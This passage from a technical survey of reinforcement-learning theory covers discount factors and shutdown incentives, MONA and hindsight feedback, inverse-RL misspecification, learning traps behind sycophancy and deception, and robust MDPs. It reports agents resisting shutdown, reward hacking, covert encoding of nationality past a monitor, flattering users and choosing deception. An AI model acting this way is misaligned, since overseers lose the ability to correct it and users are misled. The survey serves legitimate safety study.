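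Turner and colleagues prove one result that holds at every γ, but only if the more flexible action offers an exact, step-for-step copy of everything the other action offers. The lobby doesn't meet this condition because shutting down takes one step and reaching a room takes two. Their result about shutdown applies much more widely, but only to agents that maximize their average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. If any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown as make it optimal to end up there.

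Turner and colleagues conjectured that power-seeking also occurs when γ is merely close to 1. The difficulty is that a reward received only once does not affect average reward. An agent that earns nothing for running and a one-time reward of 20 points for shutting down averages zero either way, but at any γ below 1 it does better to shut down. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows that such cases are exceptions. For almost all reward functions, average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies have the same tendencies. The tendency to avoid shutdown therefore extends to γ close enough to 1, but how close depends on the reward function.

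The theorems count the reward functions for which power-seeking is optimal, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it may still be hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They also acknowledge that trained policies are rarely optimal. The theorems do support the claim that a long horizon removes one reason an agent might accept shutdown, namely that it gives little weight to what it could do later.

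### Why designers choose a γ they don't mean

One reason to set γ low is to save computation. Another is that training can break down when γ is high. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), the goal was to maximize total undiscounted reward, but a standard algorithm failed on the task once γ exceeded 0.99.

A short horizon can also give better results when the model is inaccurate, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguish the γ used for planning from γ_eval, the discount factor used to evaluate the resulting policy. They argue that a low γ prevents overfitting because it gives the planner fewer ways to fit its policy to chance patterns in the data.

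For a fixed reward, the number of policies that could be optimal under *some* dynamics never falls as γ rises. At γ = 0 there is normally only one, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, almost every policy eventually qualifies. The proof changes the dynamics so that actions sometimes leave the agent where it is. If every action has a 91 percent chance of doing so, an agent with γ = 0.99 ranks policies exactly as an agent with γ = 0.9 does under the original dynamics. So any policy that could be optimal at 0.9 could also be optimal at 0.99.

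Suppose the planner estimates its transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state. Let R_max be the largest reward, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning γ. With probability at least 1−δ, planning loses at most

R_max [ 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ) ] + (2R_max / (1−γ)²) √( log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

The term in square brackets is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The term with the square root is the loss from relying on the estimated model. It grows with γ, because the horizon is squared and |Π| gets larger, and it shrinks as data accumulates. The best γ therefore tends to be an intermediate value, and it rises with the amount of data.

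The bound explains the trade-off but isn't a useful guarantee. With ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and twenty samples of each action, it allows a loss of about 100 or more at every γ, though no policy could earn more than 100. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and estimated models from 5 to 50 short runs. The best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the true 0.99, and rose with the number of runs. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later found that the set of possible optimal policies grows gradually with γ, so small adjustments to γ have small effects on overfitting.

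These random problems favor short-sighted planners. Each action leads to one of five states picked at random out of ten, so the effects of a mistake soon fade, and no problem contains a rare disaster thirty steps away. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and dynamics that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. The loss would probably be large in the hospital's cold store, where stock spoils long after the door is left open. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues suggest choosing γ by testing policies on data held back from planning. This worked well in their experiments, but it can't detect a harm that is missing from the data.

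*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) reports a case in health coaching where a shorter horizon did worse. A program coached simulated participants, modelled on 28 real ones, toward a goal measured over 36 weeks. A weekly discount factor γ of 0.9 did better than 0.5, which gave almost no weight to outcomes more than two weeks ahead.

The usual advice is to lengthen the horizon as the model improves, but this requires the right measure of improvement. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model that differed in how accurately they predicted the next step. On the longer planning task, the most accurate version performed worst. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three versions of one model, which also differed in how much past input they received. Still, a developer who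 lengthened the horizon because next-step accuracy had improved could easily make planning worse.

A low γ also gives an agent less reason to find out that its model is wrong. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information in its own right with one that plans only for reward. At γ = 0.9, they gathered equally little information on two tasks that needed several observations. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. A robot with a short horizon may likewise skip a three-step check for whether the floor is wet.

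### Time limits in training

Even if a designer sets γ correctly, time limits in training can shorten the agent's horizon. Engineers usually cut training into episodes of fixed length so that the agent meets many different situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks that end at the limit from tasks where the limit exists only in training. If engineers treat a training limit as a real ending, the agent learns to ignore rewards that would come after it.

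The simplest example has two states. In the safe state, the agent can wait, which earns 0 points, or jump, which earns 1 point but moves it permanently to a state where it loses 1 point on every later step. An agent that knows how much time remains learns to wait until the last step and then jump. This is correct only if the task really ends there, because otherwise the agent keeps losing points. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, learned a similar strategy. Given 300 steps and told the time remaining, it threw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

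The shutdown example shows how a time limit can hide a problem. Suppose the agent has γ = 0.99, knows the time remaining, and trains in episodes of 20 steps. Its best policy is to run for 19 steps and shut down on the last one, which is worth about 34 points, compared with 20 for obeying at once. A tester who only checks whether the agent has shut down by the end of each episode will record perfect compliance, but in deployment, where there is no last step, the agent will never shut down.

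The remedy depends on which kind of limit it is. If the limit is real, Pardo and colleagues give the agent the remaining time as an input. If it exists only in training, they change how the agent learns from the final step. Many learning algorithms update the value of a state toward the reward r plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, and drop that estimate when an episode ends. Pardo and colleagues keep it when the clock caused the ending:

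target = r, if the task really ended (the robot fell, for example)
target = r + γ V̂(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out

With this change, an agent trained on 200-step episodes of Hopper then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The method needs V̂ to be accurate for states near the time limit and beyond, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the start states enough for the agent to learn about those later states.

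### Short horizons on purpose

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue for a short horizon as a safety measure, whereas in the cases so far it has been a compromise or an accident. They are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that are harmless individually but together amount to something its designers would reject. Human overseers may not recognize such a plan, so they can't penalize it. But if later rewards don't affect how training adjusts earlier actions, training gives the agent no reason to learn the plan.

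An agent with γ = 0 would normally be useless for long tasks. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, therefore adds a second reward, in which an overseer judges how useful each action will be later:

choose the action a that maximizes r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The agent gets all its foresight from the overseer, and none from its own experience of which actions turn out well. The overseer must base its approval on what it predicts an action will lead to, and the approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

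Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made passing easy. The MONA model got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on hidden tests.
- A language model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow was right only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, which its monitor missed. The MONA model did not.
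- In a grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long horizon, it blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes to collect the reward twice. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in one.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate horizons in the grid world. Longer horizons led to more hacking, but when the overseer's judgments were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

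MONA's developers acknowledge that it does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. It also rules out good plans that no overseer would understand in advance, like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The developers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

One practical difficulty is where the approval comes from. In the original grid world experiment, the results files show hacking in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training and in none with MONA, whose agent did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. That approval came from a perfect overseer, which *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced with classifiers trained on examples. The best version never hacked but did the task only 11.9 percent of the time. The agents may not have learned enough,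 since Heath trained them for at most about 3,000 steps and the original used about a million, and an agent that does almost nothing will also rarely hack.

### Feedback that comes too early

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue nearly the opposite. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give responses that people rate highly. People usually rate a response right after the conversation, before acting on the advice. The rating therefore depends on how well they *expect* things to go, and the model can raise it by making them too optimistic.

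The proposed remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has a second model simulate what the user does next and how it turns out. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't improve the simulated product by exaggerating its qualities.

To test this, Liang and colleagues trained two shopping assistants from the same small model, Llama-3-8B, one on ordinary feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. A larger language model gave the feedback in place of human raters. They then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other. Straight after the conversation, people rated the assistants almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. Once people learned whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rates, based on whether buyers chose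 to return the product, were 64 and 23 percent. On a scale where −1 means buying something unsuitable, 0 buying nothing and 1 buying the cheapest suitable product, the averages were −0.16 and 0.43, so customers of the assistant trained on ordinary feedback would on average have done better to buy nothing.

One can call this a reward error, since satisfaction is a poor proxy for a good purchase, but it is equally a horizon error, because the same people gave accurate ratings when asked later.

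The two papers give conflicting advice, since RLHS shows evaluators the consequences that MONA withholds from them. Farquhar and colleagues respond that flattering a user is a single-step hack and that other methods should deal with it, because feedback based on outcomes brings back multi-step hacking. They support this with a version of the loan task in which approval depended on the decision that a separate, frozen model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality to that model instead.

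That experiment closely resembles RLHS, with the frozen model in place of the simulated customer. The important difference seems to be how each study scored the outcome. The loan score rewarded using nationality, so looking further ahead gave the agent more ways to do something wrong. In the shopping study, looking further ahead exposed the assistant's false claims because the score measured what the customer needed. Hindsight helps if the outcome measure is sound and the agent can't tamper with it, but most real tasks have outcomes that are harder to score than whether a television has the right resolution.

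Work from 2026 has mostly moved toward longer-term feedback. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, argues that ratings from a single session favour agreement and validation even when these conflict with how people fare later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting people's judgments repeatedly as consequences unfold. Both papers mainly argue for their approaches rather than test them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, so that developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores each of an agent's actions after seeing its result. This is the outcome-dependent feedback that MONA rules out, although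 the scorer in the paper's examples sees only the immediate result of each action.

### When each error is dangerous

A short horizon is dangerous when serious harm arrives late and nothing penalizes the agent sooner. A long horizon is dangerous when the agent could use the extra steps to corrupt its reward or avoid correction, or when its model is unreliable that far ahead. The same agent can face both dangers, and then there may be no safe γ. For example, if the harm from the shortcut came after 200 steps instead of 100, the agent would avoid the shortcut only if γ were above about 0.966, but it would still shut down only if γ were below 0.95. Planning for the worst-case dynamics doesn't solve this, because such planners normally take γ as given.

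MONA avoids using γ for both purposes. At γ = 0.9, an overseer who foresees the harm can deduct 2 points as soon as the agent takes the shortcut. The agent will then avoid the shortcut and still shut down on request. If the overseer doesn't foresee the harm, the agent takes the shortcut. A far-sighted agent with an accurate model would have avoided the shortcut without the deduction, but would also have refused to shut down.

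## Theory: learning while the model of the world stays wrong

So far, the wrong dynamics or discount factor have stayed fixed while an agent planned with them. Learning might fix such errors. A program can watch people to find out what they want, and an agent can revise its model when its predictions fail. But every learner makes assumptions, and if one is false, more data may not correct the error and can even entrench it.

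### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, is one such case. Its behavioural model is a function f that maps each reward to a policy. Suppose the person's true reward is R* and they actually choose by a function g. The program observes the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward R̂ that satisfies f(R̂) = g(R*). The behavioural model is misspecified if f and g differ.

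*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists three common behavioural models. One assumes optimal choice, and the other two add some randomness. Boltzmann rationality assumes that people pick action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the best value they can achieve after taking a, and β measures how reliably they choose the better action. Maximal causal entropy assumes that people maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

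Under any of these models, two kinds of change to a reward leave behaviour exactly as it was:

- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the start state. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount.
- *S′-redistribution* moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It might raise the reward for a fall and lower the reward for staying upright.

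The program can never distinguish between such rewards. This is harmless if its γ and dynamics are both correct, because the rewards then also rank all policies in the same order. If either is wrong, the program treats rewards as equivalent when they are not.

To say how bad this is, one needs a distance between rewards. Ordinary Euclidean distance won't do. Doubling every reward changes no decision but can move the reward function a long way, while a very small reward function and its exact negative are close together and rank policies in opposite orders. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate use a measure called the STARC distance. To calculate it for two reward functions:

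1. Take all the rewards that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can produce from each one, and keep the smallest, as measured by Euclidean length.
2. Divide each result by its length, so that both have length 1. (A reward that is indifferent between all policies has length 0 and stays as it is.)
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between them.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It also limits the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. If the wrong reward ranks a new policy at least as high as the current one, switching to the new policy loses at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies.

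### Opposite rewards, identical behaviour

Suppose a porter can carry a parcel straight to the ward or stop at the nurses' station on the way. Going straight is worth 1 point to the porter and stopping nothing, so the porter goes straight. The porter's discount factor is 0.95, but the program watching the porter assumes 0.94.

A second reward function is the same as the first, except that it also subtracts 940 points for entering the station and adds 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.94, these additions come to −940 + 0.94 × 1,000 = 0. Stopping is still worth nothing, so the second reward explains the porter's behaviour just as well as the true one. At γ = 0.95, they come to −940 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 10, and stopping becomes better than going straight.

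A better estimate of γ doesn't solve the problem. If the program assumed γ = 0.9499, a charge of 94,990 points and a payment of 100,000 would have the same effect.

A robot that optimizes the second reward with the same wrong γ of 0.94 will still go straight to the ward, because the two errors cancel. If someone corrects its discount factor, it will begin to stop at the station.

Errors in the dynamics work the same way. Suppose the true chance of slipping on the wet floor is 21 percent but the program assumes 20 percent, and suppose the reward is changed by adding 8,000 points for each fall and subtracting 2,000 for each safe crossing. At the assumed risk, these changes average 0.2 × 8,000 − 0.8 × 2,000 = 0 points per crossing, so the program could not rule them out by watching the porter, however long it watched. At the true risk they average 100 points per crossing, so a robot with the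 changed reward and the correct slip risk would cross the wet floor as often as it could.

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens very generally. If potential shaping leaves a behavioural model unchanged, and the assumed γ differs at all from the person's, then nobody can guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one. This requires only that actions affect what happens next. They prove a matching theorem for any error in the dynamics, even in a single transition, when S′-redistribution leaves the behavioural model unchanged. Both theorems apply to all three common models.

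The 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. The proof uses two rewards at distance 1 that the program can't tell apart, so whatever it infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but by their formula orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. An error of 0.5 is still very large, equal to the distance between a real preference and complete indifference.

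By contrast, the program can be wrong by any amount about β in the Boltzmann model. If it assumes that people choose twice as reliably as they do, it infers rewards half as large, which doesn't change any ranking.

The 2024 paper also considers small errors of any kind in the observed policy, such as those from watching someone for a limited time. None of the usual models that vary smoothly with the reward can guarantee a good inference under these errors either. Someone who very slightly prefers the corridor behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers the detour, so a small error in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. This seems less worrying than the results about γ and the dynamics, because a person who barely cares which route the robot takes loses little if it takes the wrong one. The STARC distance does not reflect this small loss because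 it rescales every reward to the same length.

### How much a worst case should count

The theorems concern a guarantee that must hold for every possible reward function, so one counterexample is enough to break the guarantee, even an unrealistic one that values a fall at 8,000 points. A program with common-sense assumptions about rewards would reject such a reward function.

Skalse and Abate accept part of this. Their definitions allow the set of rewards to be restricted, which they note might remove the troublesome pairs. They also describe a probabilistic version, in which a guarantee over a set of likely rewards holds with high probability if the true reward probably belongs to that set and the program is biased toward rewards in it. They caution that someone has to choose the set without accidentally excluding the true reward.

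The hospital example shows how much a restriction can help. Suppose the engineers know that a fall is worth between −100 and 0 points, and its true value is −50. The inferred value can then be wrong by at most 50 points. If the program assumes a slip risk of 20 percent and the true risk is 21 percent, the largest shift that fits the data is about 0.6 points per crossing, which is too small to matter when the two routes differ by about 9 points. If the program assumes 0.1 percent and the true risk is 20 percent, the shift can be about 10 points, roughly the difference between the routes.

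In this example, prior knowledge makes the damage proportional to the error in the dynamics. This improves on the theorems, but it helps least when the program's model of the world is badly wrong.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a program cannot recover both a reward and a behavioural model from one set of observations just by preferring the simplest combined explanation. It also needs some outside information about the person's beliefs or patience. Skalse and Abate recommend combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data and inspecting the rewards that it produces.

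### A person who has the buttons the wrong way round

People can also go wrong when they write the reward themselves. In the button example from *Expectation Alignment*, one button leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the agent can do nothing more after pressing either. A supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the buttons, so they write a reward that favours the button they believe is safe. The agent presses it and ends up in the unsafe state.

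The agent has followed the reward perfectly, and its model of the buttons is correct. The supervisor holds the false belief. *Expectation Alignment* generalizes the example with a theorem that, for some pairs of human and robot models, no single reward produces the desired behaviour in both. Searching for the person's one "true" reward can therefore be a mistake.

The example depends on rewards being a function of only the current state and the action. The agent takes no action after pressing a button, so only the presses can earn points. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work even if the supervisor mixed up the buttons. This is another reason to attach rewards to outcomes, but doing so doesn't help with outcomes that the supervisor thinks are impossible. Someone who is sure that the floor is always dry may see no need to penalize falling.

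*Expectation Alignment* proposes recovering what the person expected to happen, since expectations carry over from one model to another better than rewards do. It formalizes an expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits certain states, such as "never" or "at least sometimes". The method then plans with the written reward in the person's model. The person may want the agent to avoid states that no optimal policy visits in that model, and states that every optimal policy visits may be goals. If the agent can't satisfy all these possible expectations in the real environment, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict.

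In tests on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, the method needed an average of between 1.4 and about 14 questions per problem. A simplified version of an earlier method, inverse reward design, asked no questions and violated an average of between about one and six expectations. A simulated user answered every question correctly, and the method already had a complete copy of the user's mistaken model. In practice, finding out what the user wrongly believes would probably be the hardest part.

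### Learning from data that one's own actions produce

The other case is an agent that learns about the world directly. In the simplest version, it takes an action, observes a consequence and updates its model. It can only choose among the models it can represent. If none of them is correct, the agent settles for the one that fits best, and which one that is can depend on the agent's past actions.

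The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced an equilibrium concept for this situation in 2016. Let Q(·|a) be the true probabilities of each consequence of action a, and Q_θ(·|a) the probabilities according to the model with parameter θ. An agent that takes each action a with frequency π(a) ends up with the models that minimize

Σ π(a) KL( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) ), summed over the actions a

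where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An action is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if always taking it produces data whose best-fitting model makes that same action look best. With a correct model among the candidates, an agent that has tried everything often enough would learn the truth. Without one, the agent can be rational at every step and still never find the better action.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems. In its basic example, a user believes something false, and an assistant can either agree with the user or correct them. Suppose users approve of 60 percent of agreements and 90 percent of corrections. The assistant's reward is approval, so honesty earns more reward on average.

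The assistant's model has only one parameter, θ. It predicts that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ. The model can't represent a user who likes both, because the two probabilities must sum to 1.

An assistant that always agrees sees 60 percent approval and sets θ to 0.6. It then predicts that only 40 percent of corrections would win approval, so it keeps agreeing. An assistant that always corrects sees 90 percent approval, sets θ to 0.1, and keeps correcting. Both actions are Berk-Nash equilibria, although agreeing earns much less approval than correcting.

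Occasional experiments don't fix the agreeable assistant. Suppose that out of 100 replies it agrees 90 times and wins approval 54 times, then corrects the user 10 times and wins approval 9 times. The one-parameter model counts the 54 approvals and the one failed correction as evidence that users like agreement, so the best fit is θ = 55/100. The assistant therefore predicts 45 percent approval for corrections, even though 90 percent of its corrections were approved, and goes back to agreeing. It would have to correct the user in more than 20 percent of its replies before the model favored correction. AI agents in the incidents of July 2026 similarly explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

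An assistant with a separate estimate for each action would not have this problem. It might still settle on agreeing if it never tried anything else, but a modest number of corrections would show it the better option. Xu and colleagues work out what happens for every combination of approval rates. Leaving out the borderline cases, there are four:

| True approval rates | One-parameter model | Separate estimate for each action |
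|---|---|---|
| Agreement above 50%, correction below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Agreement below 50%, correction above | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above 50% | Either one can become permanent | Whichever is higher |
| Both below 50% | Keeps switching | Whichever is higher |

The switching happens because, whichever action the assistant takes, it comes to expect more approval from the other. If users approve of 20 percent of agreements and 40 percent of corrections, an assistant that has been agreeing predicts 80 percent approval for corrections. After correcting for a while, it predicts 60 percent approval for agreement. To cover such cases, Xu and colleagues use Esponda and Pouzo's broader concept of *Berk-Nash rationalizability*. A set of actions qualifies if the agent can justify each one by a model that best fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. They propose calling an AI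 system safe only if none of its rationalizable actions is unsafe.

An assistant with a correct model learns to be honest whenever users approve of corrections more often than agreements. With the one-parameter model, it is certain to learn honesty only if users approve of more than 50 percent of corrections and fewer than 50 percent of agreements. If all combinations of approval rates were equally likely, the wrong model would reduce the share of combinations in which honesty is certain from a half to a quarter. The wrong model can also help, although the paper emphasizes this less. If users approve of 90 percent of agreements and 60 percent of corrections, an assistant with a correct model learns to flatter them, while one with the wrong model may settle permanently on honesty.

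The analysis assumes that the agent never checks whether even its best model predicts well. The agreeable assistant predicted 45 percent approval for corrections and got approval for nine out of ten. If its prediction were right, a result at least that good would happen about once in 220 tries. An agent that compared its predictions with its results for each action separately would soon have reason to doubt the whole set of models. Xu and colleagues' agents don't make this comparison, and theory can't establish whether a trained language model does.

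### Misjudging the risk of getting caught

Xu and colleagues use the same mathematics for hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood. Their account of strategic deception needs a different model. An agent can be honest and earn 10 points, or deceive and either earn 100 or lose 100 if it gets caught. Deception is worth more only if the risk of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

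The agent learns this risk from experience, but its estimate has to stay within a fixed range. If the true risk lies outside that range, the estimate goes to the nearest end.

Suppose the true risk is 0.9 and the range is 0 to 0.1. After any number of failures, the agent estimates the risk at 0.1 and expects deception to earn 80 points on average, when it actually loses 80. Deception is then the only equilibrium, and no evidence can change that. If the range lies entirely above 0.45, the agent is always honest.

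With a risk range of 0.1 to 0.6, an agent that deceives learns that the risk is above 0.45 and stops. Honesty is the only equilibrium, but an honest agent gets no new data about the risk, so the theory also allows it to hold an optimistic belief and try deception again. Xu and colleagues call this "brittle alignment". The label may be too pessimistic for an agent that remembers its failures. The actions that a learner keeps returning to must all be rationalizable, but they may not include every rationalizable action.

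### What the experiments test

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models from four developers, which they call six model families: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B from Alibaba, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The models received no further training and learned only from a record of their ten most recent choices and results, which the experimenters included in each prompt. The two experiments together involved more than 30,000 runs and 1.5 million interactions.

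In the sycophancy experiment, a user stated something false, for example that the earth is flat, and the model had to choose between "agree" and "correct". The prompt told it to maximize a user satisfaction score and to check the record for what earned that score. The experimenters tried 100 combinations of approval rates, ran each one ten times for 50 steps, and measured behaviour in the last ten steps of each run.

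The results broadly matched the four cases. When approval was high for corrections and low for agreement, the typical agreement rate was close to zero in all six models. In the opposite case, the models agreed nearly all the time. When approval was high for both, results varied widely between runs. When it was low for both, the models switched most often.

The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not show that the models had a one-parameter picture of their users, because a much simpler rule gives a similar result: repeat an action if it worked and switch if it didn't. A follower of this rule switches on 80 percent of steps when both approval rates are 20 percent, but on only 20 percent of steps, with long runs of either action, when both rates are 80 percent. The short record makes this behaviour more likely, since after ten agreements in a row it contains no evidence about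 corrections. The experiment measured actions, not predictions. A more direct test would have been to ask each model how much approval it expected for the action it had *not* been taking.

The deception experiment used the payoffs above and varied the true risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The model chose between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it, under three prompts that each set a different range of belief. The overconfident agents chose the exploit almost every time, even when the risk was close to 1, while the pessimistic agents almost never chose it, even when the risk was zero. The agents in between chose it less often as the risk rose, but many still chose it sometimes when the risk was above 0.45.

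The prompt told the overconfident model that it was a hacker, that the risk was below 10 percent, and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so a model that carries on after repeated failures is following its instructions. The result shows that a false belief in a prompt can outweigh ten steps of contrary evidence, which matters to anyone who writes prompts for agents. But it doesn't show that training gives models fixed beliefs of this kind, or that such beliefs cause the deception people have observed in deployed systems.

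Xu and colleagues draw much stronger conclusions. They write that "safety is a discrete phase determined by the agent's epistemic priors" and does not depend continuously on the size of rewards, and that their experiments definitively rule out standard equilibrium models. The experiments don't support these conclusions, and the first is hard to reconcile with their own formula, because the threshold of 0.45 depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for getting caught were 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.08, and an agent whose estimate was stuck at 0.1 would choose honesty. A larger penalty fails only if the agent can keep believing that the risk is practically zero.

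The mathematics does support the narrower claim that an agent whose set of possible models excludes the true one can settle permanently on a bad action, even when the reward favours a better one and the agent has plenty of data. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can believe, for example with a risk-assessing component that cannot output a probability below some minimum. They did not build such a component, since their experiments set beliefs only through prompts.

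For the hospital robot, a minimum slip risk of 3 percent would be enough to make it take the detour every evening. On evenings when the floor was dry, it would score about 1.5 points less as a result. The minimum would protect the robot from this hazard only because someone already knew that the floor might be wet, and it would not help with hazards for which nobody had set a minimum.

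## Theory: planning for the worst case with robust MDPs

An agent can choose a safe action that earns 7 points, or a risky one that earns 10 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Its designer estimates the chance of success at 0.9 but thinks it could be as low as 0.6. An ordinary planner uses the estimate, so it values the risky action at 9 and takes it. A robust planner values each action at its lowest expected reward under any dynamics the designer considers possible. It values the risky action at 6 and the safe one at 7, so it chooses the safe action. The minimum slip risk that sends the hospital robot on the detour works in the same way.

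If the chance of success really is 0.9, the robust planner gives up 2 points by playing safe, and if it is 0.6, it gains 1. Playing safe is therefore better on average only if the low figure is more than twice as likely to be right as the high one. A planner that minimized its largest possible regret would also take the risk, because doing so could fall short of the best choice by at most 1 point, compared with 2 for playing safe. Robust planning suits a designer who wants a guarantee, or who can say which errors are possible but not how likely they are.

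Now add an earlier step. The agent can stop and collect 5 points, or try a gate that leads to the choice above. The gate opens with an estimated probability of 0.9, which again could be as low as 0.6, and if it stays shut the agent gets nothing. Ignoring discounting, the three possible plans are worth:

| Plan | Estimated value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5 | 5 |
| Gate, then safe action | 6.3 | 4.2 |
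| Gate, then risky action | 8.1 | 3.6 |

An ordinary planner tries the gate and then takes the risk, while a robust planner stops. The robust planner can find this answer by dynamic programming, which works backward from the later choice instead of listing every plan. It first computes that the later choice is worth 7 in the worst case, and then that the gate is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, less than the 5 from stopping. This method gives the right answer here because the gate and the risky action can both have their low probabilities at once.

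### The general problem

A robust MDP replaces the single transition dynamics P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains all the dynamics that the designer wants to guard against. If V(π, P) is the value of policy π under dynamics P, the problem is to find the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P) ]

Researchers often describe this as a game. The agent picks a policy, and then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the dynamics in the set that are worst for that policy.

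Grand-Clément traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who noticed its resemblance to the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In 2005, Iyengar proved that dynamic programming solves the problem if nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved the same result in another paper that year. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended it to cases where nature chooses separately for each state, but the errors for different actions in the same state may be linked.

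These two conditions are the two kinds of rectangularity. The set 𝒫(s, a) contains the possible distributions over next states after action a in state s. The set 𝒫(s) contains the possible combinations of these distributions, one for each action in s.

- An uncertainty set is *sa-rectangular* if it contains every P that can be built by picking one distribution from 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action.
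- It is *s-rectangular* if it contains every P that can be built by picking one combination from 𝒫(s) for each state.

Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. The name comes from geometry. A rectangle contains every pair (x, y) with x in one interval and y in another, whereas in a disc the choice of x limits the choice of y. Similarly, a set of dynamics is s-rectangular if copying the transition probabilities at some states from one member and at the remaining states from any other always produces dynamics that are also in the set.

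Suppose a robot carries parcels upstairs using either of two lifts. Lift A works on a fraction p of trips, and lift B works exactly when A doesn't. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the set of possible dynamics is s-rectangular, because p affects only the state in which the robot chooses a lift. It isn't sa-rectangular, because the two lifts' probabilities of working must add up to 1. An sa-rectangular set that gave each lift its own range from 0 to 1 would include the case where both are always broken, so every policy would have a worst-case value of zero.

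### Why rectangularity makes the problem solvable

If the agent's policy is fixed, nature's problem is also an MDP with the same states. Its actions in state s are the members of 𝒫(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. This works only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, because in an MDP the action chosen in one state doesn't restrict the choices in other states.

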